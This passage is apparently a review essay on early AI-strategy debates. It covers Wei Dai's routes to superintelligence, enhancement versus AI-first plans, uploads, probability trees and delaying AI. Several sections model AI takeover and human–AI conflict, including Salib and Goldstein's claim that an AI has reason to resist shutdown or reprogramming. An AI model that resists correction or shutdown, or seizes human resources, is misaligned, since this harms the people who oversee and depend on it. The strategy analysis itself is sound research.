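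This depends on AIs having a reason to extend their law's protection to humans. They could protect each other's property while taking ours, as human societies have often done to outsiders. A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* also warned that the law would have to prevent any one power from taking control.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, built a formal model of conflict between humans and AIs and found that current law makes peace unlikely. AIs are the property of the companies that create them. A company has reason to shut down or reprogram an AI with the wrong goals, and the AI has reason to resist. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack even though both would prefer peace. A legal right not to be switched off would not solve this, because humans could not credibly promise to honour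 it as AIs grew more capable. A peace treaty would also fail, because after a serious breach there would be nobody left to sue.

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Humans and AIs could then make billions of small trades, and the prospect of further trade would make peace worth more than victory. If this is right, Hanson's route is less "emergent" than Dai's label suggests, because somebody has to change the law first.

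The proposal also requires humans to have something AIs want. Salib and Goldstein argue that this may remain true even when AIs are better at every valuable task, because AIs could gain by leaving some work to humans and concentrating on what they do best. That gives AIs a good reason to trade with humans, but a weaker reason to choose trade over conquest, since a much stronger AI could instead take the land and energy that humans use.

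A commenter on the outline suggested that some theoretical limit might prevent even an AI that fully understands its own code from improving itself quickly. Dai asked whether such an AI would eventually become superintelligent anyway. If so, one would still need to explain why it didn't take humans apart at that point, and any of the four emergent routes might be the explanation. Slow improvement would give people and rival AIs more time to prepare without giving the AI a motive to spare anyone.

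### The grid in late 2026

AI written from scratch came first. Large corporations, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are competing to build the most capable systems. Companies vary in how secretive they are. Anyone can download the best Chinese models, which are some months behind, while the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released.

Anthropic's planning combines several of Dai's approaches. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic published the document it uses to train its general-access Claude models. The document replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, but kept firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. The rules resemble the normative approach, but Anthropic has not written out a utility function. The explanations rely on Claude's own understanding of ethics, which is closer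 to the meta-ethical and meta-philosophical approaches, although the document does not specify a procedure for finding values or doing philosophy.

When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic's reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This is close to the corrigible approach that Shah favoured, and Dai's objection that the overseers must keep their own values intact and eventually get the philosophy right applies to it too.

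Dai's seven routes also omit an important source of human values in today's models. Developers first train a model to predict human writing, from which it learns a great deal about what people care about. Nobody writes those values out by hand, and the model doesn't arrive at them independently. Nesov's argument that complex values won't appear in an AI by chance doesn't rule this out, because the model gets them from human writing. But a model can describe human values without acting on them, so developers train it further.

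No company has left all the others behind so far, so late 2026 falls on the competitive side of Dai's last choice. If one company doubled its pace of progress while an equal rival kept to the old pace, it would gain a year's lead every year. That would be a large commercial advantage, but it would not be a local FOOM unless the speed-up kept causing further speed-ups. Outsiders may struggle to tell whether this is happening, because the companies have not released their strongest models.

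## From a list of scenarios to a choice of strategy

A week after posting the outline, Dai asked in which direction "we" (the Singularity Institute, FHI and the readers of LessWrong) should nudge the future to get a good Singularity. Dai assumed that people would want at least one Friendly superintelligence sooner or later, whether written from scratch or developed from human minds. Dai thought a world with nothing smarter than today's humans was unlikely to last for billions of years, and that without a Friendly superintelligence, either an unFriendly one would eventually arise or civilisation would collapse.

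The best route then depends largely on how hard it is to write an FAI from scratch. If the job needs at least ten people with IQs of 200, for example, there is little point in pushing for de novo AI first. Dai suspected that the chance of success at current levels of human intelligence was low, even with unlimited money, and that the risk of building a UFAI by accident, or helping someone else build one, was high. Building an FAI must require some minimum intelligence, and humans seem at best barely smart enough to build a UFAI. Since an FAI has to meet an extra requirement, it would be a surprising coincidence if both required the same minimum intelligence.

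Dai therefore favoured producing more geniuses by cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay all significant AI projects until those children had grown up and could work on FAI. Enhancing adults, or uploading people and then enhancing the uploads, would serve the same purpose. Dai also thought failure would be less bad under these plans, because even a disaster caused by enhanced humans would probably leave a future partly shaped by human values.

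Much of this depends on the word "barely". One commenter thought humans were well above the threshold for general AI, given that they had developed probability theory in the last 500 years, utility theory in the last 100 and a formal theory of causality in the last 50. The commenter argued that even one more breakthrough per century would be enough within 500 years. Dai replied that only the next 100 years mattered, because if AI takes longer than that, uploads or enhanced humans will probably arrive first without any special effort. The commenter found Dai's intuition much more plausible over that shorter period.

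### How the risk depends on the builders

Dai also suggested that the risk of accidentally building a UFAI rises and then falls as the builders' intelligence increases. Dai didn't explain why, but the invented numbers below show how this could happen.

| Builders | Chance they can build a superintelligence | Chance it is unFriendly if they do | Chance of an accidental UFAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
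| Of average ability | 1% | 99% | 1% |
| As able as today's best researchers | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Far more able than anyone today | 95% | 10% | 9.5% |

This curve is a problem for Dai's plan. If today's researchers are barely able to build a UFAI, they may still be on the rising side of the curve, where making them slightly smarter increases the danger. Enhancement would have to move researchers past the peak before anyone finished an AI. Creating a large group of von Neumanns might do that, but embryo selection that adds a few IQ points per generation could leave humanity near the peak for a long time.

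Several commenters doubted that smarter people would be safer, since smarter people might respond to the same economic and political pressures as everyone else and build UFAI faster. Dai answered that smarter people would find the danger more obvious. He argued that they would also see less difference in difficulty between FAI and UFAI, and so have less reason to neglect safety to save effort. If even researchers of von Neumann's ability couldn't attempt FAI safely, Dai expected them to realise this and look for a more indirect route, such as creating a still more capable group.

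A later commenter pointed out that getting very smart people to work on reducing AI risk is itself an alignment problem, since they might decide to speed up AI or do nothing about the risk. Events since 2011 support this objection. The heads of the leading AI companies are very capable, and several have publicly warned about the dangers of AI, yet their companies still compete to build it.

### The case for AI first

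Yudkowsky had argued for the opposite order in 2008. If AI is much harder than enhancing humans, working on FAI in the meantime does no harm. But waiting for enhanced humans could be fatal if AI is easier, much as building a 747 is easier than enlarging a bird to the same size. He therefore saw only a small range of possibilities in which deliberately not working on FAI would help. He was not very confident that FAI was easier or safer than enhancement, and said he might change jobs if someone found an enhancement technique that was easier, safer and powerful enough.

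Dai thought this overlooked a plausible case, in which UFAI and human enhancement are about equally difficult and FAI is much harder. An FAI project would then take resources from enhancement and make UFAI more likely. It could leak ideas and code to less careful groups, spur competitors to start their own projects, or produce a UFAI by mistake. Its members would also find it hard to campaign against AI while building one.

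Another commenter replied that enhancement would probably be too slow, because once people can build a UFAI, someone will do so within a few decades. Dai agreed that time might be short but noted that the same deadline applies to FAI. FAI is at least as hard as UFAI, so it will take at least as long even if UFAI turns out to be easy. The difficulty of enhancing humans is independent of both, so enhancement has a better chance of arriving in time. This argument is logically sound, but it leaves out the time children take to grow up.

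The disagreement about knowledge is harder to settle. A commenter pointed out that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, which is how the same species could invent both windmills and space shuttles. Dai thought a slightly less intelligent species might invent windmills by trial and error but never master the mathematics needed for shuttles. The commenter expected such a species to get there eventually if it developed science and its civilisation survived. But getting there eventually isn't good enough if someone else is about to build a UFAI, and trial and error is a poor way to learn about FAI if the first serious error is fatal.

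Dai acted on these views by mostly giving up work on decision theory, which seemed to help UFAI as much as FAI. Ethics and metaphilosophy seemed safer. A critic objected that a few people dropping the subject would hardly slow anyone down, and that delaying catastrophe is worth little unless someone eventually builds an FAI. Dai replied that this small community included a large share of the people trying to get decision theory right for AI, so its choices might matter more than the critic thought. In hindsight, Dai's caution probably had little effect on the arrival of powerful AI, because developers didn't need a finished decision theory to build today's language models.

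Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute and then MIRI, took up the enhancement argument in September 2013 and listed Dai's outline among the earlier articles on it. He thought people with IQs of 130 to 170 could figure out FAI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing against UFAI, which he considered strictly easier than FAI. If they failed, he expected it to be because they lacked rationality and philosophical skill, and he wasn't confident that these keep improving with IQ above about 140.

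Muehlhauser's main worry about enhancement was that a powerful technique would probably spread widely and speed up economic growth and science, including AI research. He leaned towards thinking a slower-growing world had a better chance of FAI. Keeping a technique secret would avoid the problem but seemed very difficult. He suggested that a technique with a 10% chance of causing cancer might appeal only to people devoted to FAI.

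One commenter thought ordinary researchers might well be able to build an FAI, but that Muehlhauser should have asked how often a team that believes it has succeeded is right, and whether that improves between an IQ of 150 and one of 200. Another said AGI was only about ten years away if someone put enough resources into it, which would make a 50-to-150-year research programme irrelevant. That forecast was too early, but it was a better guide to planning, because the race that Muehlhauser set aside is now under way.

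### Whether to hurry uploads

Uploads offered a possible compromise, since they might give researchers more time to think before anyone built a de novo AI. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon (2011) reported that the vast majority of participants in an informal poll, taken at a workshop held with the 2009 Singularity Summit, thought uploads would provide a safer route to AGI.

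Salamon gave three reasons. First, people already know a good deal about human psychology, so they could choose suitable candidates and design institutions for uploads in advance. Second, many copies of fast uploads could monitor later, less humanlike AIs. Third, uploads would supply much more research thinking for each unit of computing power, which would favour AI designs based on deep understanding over those that rely on enormous amounts of hardware.

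A two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit considered whether to accelerate brain uploading. Its participants put the chance of a good outcome at only about 14% if de novo AI came first, whether Friendly or not. Yet their collective best guess was that humanity should not accelerate uploading. The most important tiebreaker was that they expected work on uploading to bring machine superintelligence sooner, if it changed the date at all, and an earlier date seemed to lower the chance of success.

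These conclusions are compatible, because uploads can be safer than de novo AI even if trying to get them sooner is dangerous. The participants worried about "neuromorphic" AI, which borrows the brain's methods without copying any particular person. Researchers trying to build uploads might learn enough about the brain to make such an AI first, and it wouldn't have a particular person's values. A commenter doubted this, arguing that you could have artificial neurons and still not know how to build a mind, just as you can with transistors. Another replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for intelligence and that the brain is a working example of how to connect them.

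The workshop report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the organisers had collected opinions. A reader also noticed that none of the participants seemed to be academic neuroscientists. Their absence matters because, according to Armstrong, people who knew the most neurobiology generally thought it harder to get neuromorphic AI from partial emulation work. Armstrong favoured uploads, partly because people could tell an AI to do whatever a particular upload would advise after a thousand subjective years of thought. Opinion leaned weakly towards uploads at FHI and weakly against them at the workshop. The reader who compared the two found no strong case for pushing either way.

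Dai asked whether the timing argument also meant that nobody should speed up de novo AI, and Muehlhauser agreed that it did. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes the general approach as holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. The approach is hard to apply when the same research advances both kinds of technology. Dai thought there might be more ways to help uploads without helping neuromorphic AI than to help FAI without helping AI in general.

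Dai also thought a race to build uploads would be fairer than a race to build AGI directly. An FAI project needs far more resources than its AGI rivals because its task is harder, but groups building uploads all have the same task. A careful group would therefore need only a small lead, and could then use its fast uploads to think for thousands of subjective years. Dai's critic answered that careless groups would get fast researchers too, unless the careful group controlled the technology. Dai thought whoever gained such control would have no strong reason to rush into AGI. The critic replied that they might do so anyway out of "natural stupidity."

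In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), Hanson considered what else might be at stake in the timing of uploads, which he calls "ems". People who think life at subsistence wages is an abomination will want to delay or prevent uploads. Those who think the uploads' lives would be worth living may see their vast numbers as a reason to hurry. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement about whether such lives are good. Delay also gives people more time to think, though some expect serious thinking to begin only when uploads are visibly on the way.

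The timing argument weakened as people came to expect AGI sooner. If de novo AI will soon arrive anyway, faster work on uploads is less likely to determine when superintelligence appears. Foresight Institute (2023) accordingly held a workshop on whether a concerted effort could produce uploads in time to reduce the risk from unaligned AI. The organisers said the strategy would work only if AGI was not extremely close, if much faster progress on uploads was possible, and if hurrying didn't create other risks. Current estimates still put human emulation decades away, so the first two conditions look very hard to meet.

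### Trying to put numbers on strategy

Muehlhauser began the series *AI Risk and Opportunity* in 2012 to work through Dai's question systematically. The questions in its introduction include how to predict technology, how to avoid an AI arms race, which problems are safe to discuss, and how to stabilise the world long enough to work on Friendly AI slowly.

In April 2012 he tried a probability tree. It first branched on which development would come first, with illustrative probabilities of 1% for FAI, 52% for UFAI, 7% for uploads, 35% for some other doom and 5% for anything else. Later branches would show what happened next and how an action changed the odds. His example of an action was a safety-minded private group investing at least $30 billion in uploads within 30 years.

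The method makes strategies easy to compare, but the result can depend on uncertain estimates. Suppose half of the futures in which uploads come first end well. If the private group raises the chance of uploads first from 7% to 10%, and only replaces futures that would have ended badly, it adds 1.5 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome. Doubling the direct chance of FAI from 1% to 2% adds only one point, so the investment in uploads looks better. But if only a quarter of upload-first futures end well, the investment adds 0.75 points and FAI research looks better. Nobody knew which fraction was closer to the truth.

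Muehlhauser thought a useful tree might need hundreds or thousands of branching points, too large a project for him at the time. He also worried that filling it with made-up probabilities might not help. One commenter objected that the categories didn't match what people could actually work on, saying that ordinary AI research might produce an FAI after a simple insight, and an attempt at FAI might produce its own kind of UFAI.

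In August 2012 Dai asked Muehlhauser why the Singularity Institute and LessWrong had produced no good strategists. Muehlhauser blamed shortages of time, money and people, and said two of the institute's most knowledgeable strategists had become unavailable. Dai thought there was a deeper problem, which was that people seemed to have no way to weigh such different considerations against each other except by intuition, and intuition seemed especially unreliable on this subject. For example, Dai had no idea how to calculate a limit on how confident a small, secret team could reasonably be that its FAI design was correct, and thought that question alone could take a team several years.

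Muehlhauser replied that qualitative work normally comes before quantitative work, and that researchers could already study some parts of the problem with data, such as trends in computer performance. He expected to recommend policies that looked promising and would also help researchers learn more about the problem. Trying to set up an FAI team, for instance, would show how feasible one was. This is sensible advice when experiments are cheap and mistakes are reversible, but it doesn't settle the kind of choice Dai wanted help with, such as whether to give the next million dollars to FAI, uploads or genetics.

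People have since assigned probabilities to smaller trees. *AI Probability Trees* summarises the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2022 estimates. He gave a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would become possible by 2070, followed by conditional probabilities of 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95% for the remaining steps to an existential catastrophe. Multiplying all six gives about 5%. Carlsmith no longer fully endorses these figures.

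In another interview, also published as *AI Probability Trees*, the AI researcher Katja Grace estimated that goal-directed AIs would control most AI tools in 70% of worlds and achieve their goals in 90% of those. In half of the resulting worlds, most AI-controlled resources would serve bad goals. Multiplying these estimates gives about 32%. The 5% and 32% figures differ partly because the two trees define bad outcomes differently. The trees make it easier to find where people disagree, but their inputs are still largely the intuitions that worried Dai.

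Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy group, argues that neither AI expertise nor forecasting methods give reliable predictions here, and recommends using scenario planning alongside forecasts. Planners can look for actions that help in several scenarios even if they disagree about the odds of each. This approach doesn't help much with Dai's hardest choice, whether to accelerate uploads, because doing so may help in one scenario and bring disaster sooner in another.

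### Delaying or preventing AI

Dai wanted to delay AI so that people could become capable of building it safely. Muehlhauser also considered preventing it permanently. His 2013 post listed four stable outcomes: Friendly AI, unFriendly AI, extinction from another cause, and a world government powerful enough to stop AGI. In his 2011 post, Dai assumed that a world without a Friendly superintelligence would eventually get an unFriendly one or collapse, so he didn't treat such a government as a lasting alternative.

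Dai's own 2019 list, *AI Safety "Success Stories"*, includes a version of delay in which world powers limit AI development to give safety researchers more time, while weaker and relatively safe systems improve people's lives. *60+ Possible Futures* includes ten futures in which people prevent AGI altogether. Some involve a treaty limiting computation, total surveillance, or a tax that makes AGI research too expensive. In others, people act only after an AI disaster, or terrorists frighten researchers away. In one, people enhance their own intelligence and then find a way to stop AGI for good. Dai's 2011 plan also begins with enhancing people's intelligence, but gives the enhanced people a different task.

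Dai's 2011 post didn't explain how anyone would delay AI. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) proposes hard national and international limits on computation, verified by security features in the hardware. Such limits are more practical for AI that needs large numbers of specialised chips than for the kind of program many people feared in 2011, which a small secret team could run on ordinary computers. They would become less effective if researchers learned to build equally capable systems with much less computing power.

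Armstrong thought in 2012 that attempts to stop people from building dangerous AI would probably fail, and preferred to help companies make their systems safer. Grace later gave a 25% chance that policy would slow AGI by ten years, and estimated that such a delay would reduce the harm by 30%. Together, these estimates imply that policy would reduce the expected harm by 7.5%. That is modest, but a campaign that made the delay certain would reduce it by the full 30%.

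Dai's plan needed a delay about twice as long as the one Grace considered, because a generation of researchers would take about twenty years to grow up. A pause of a few months might let evaluators find faults in a particular model, but it would not make the people in charge more intelligent.
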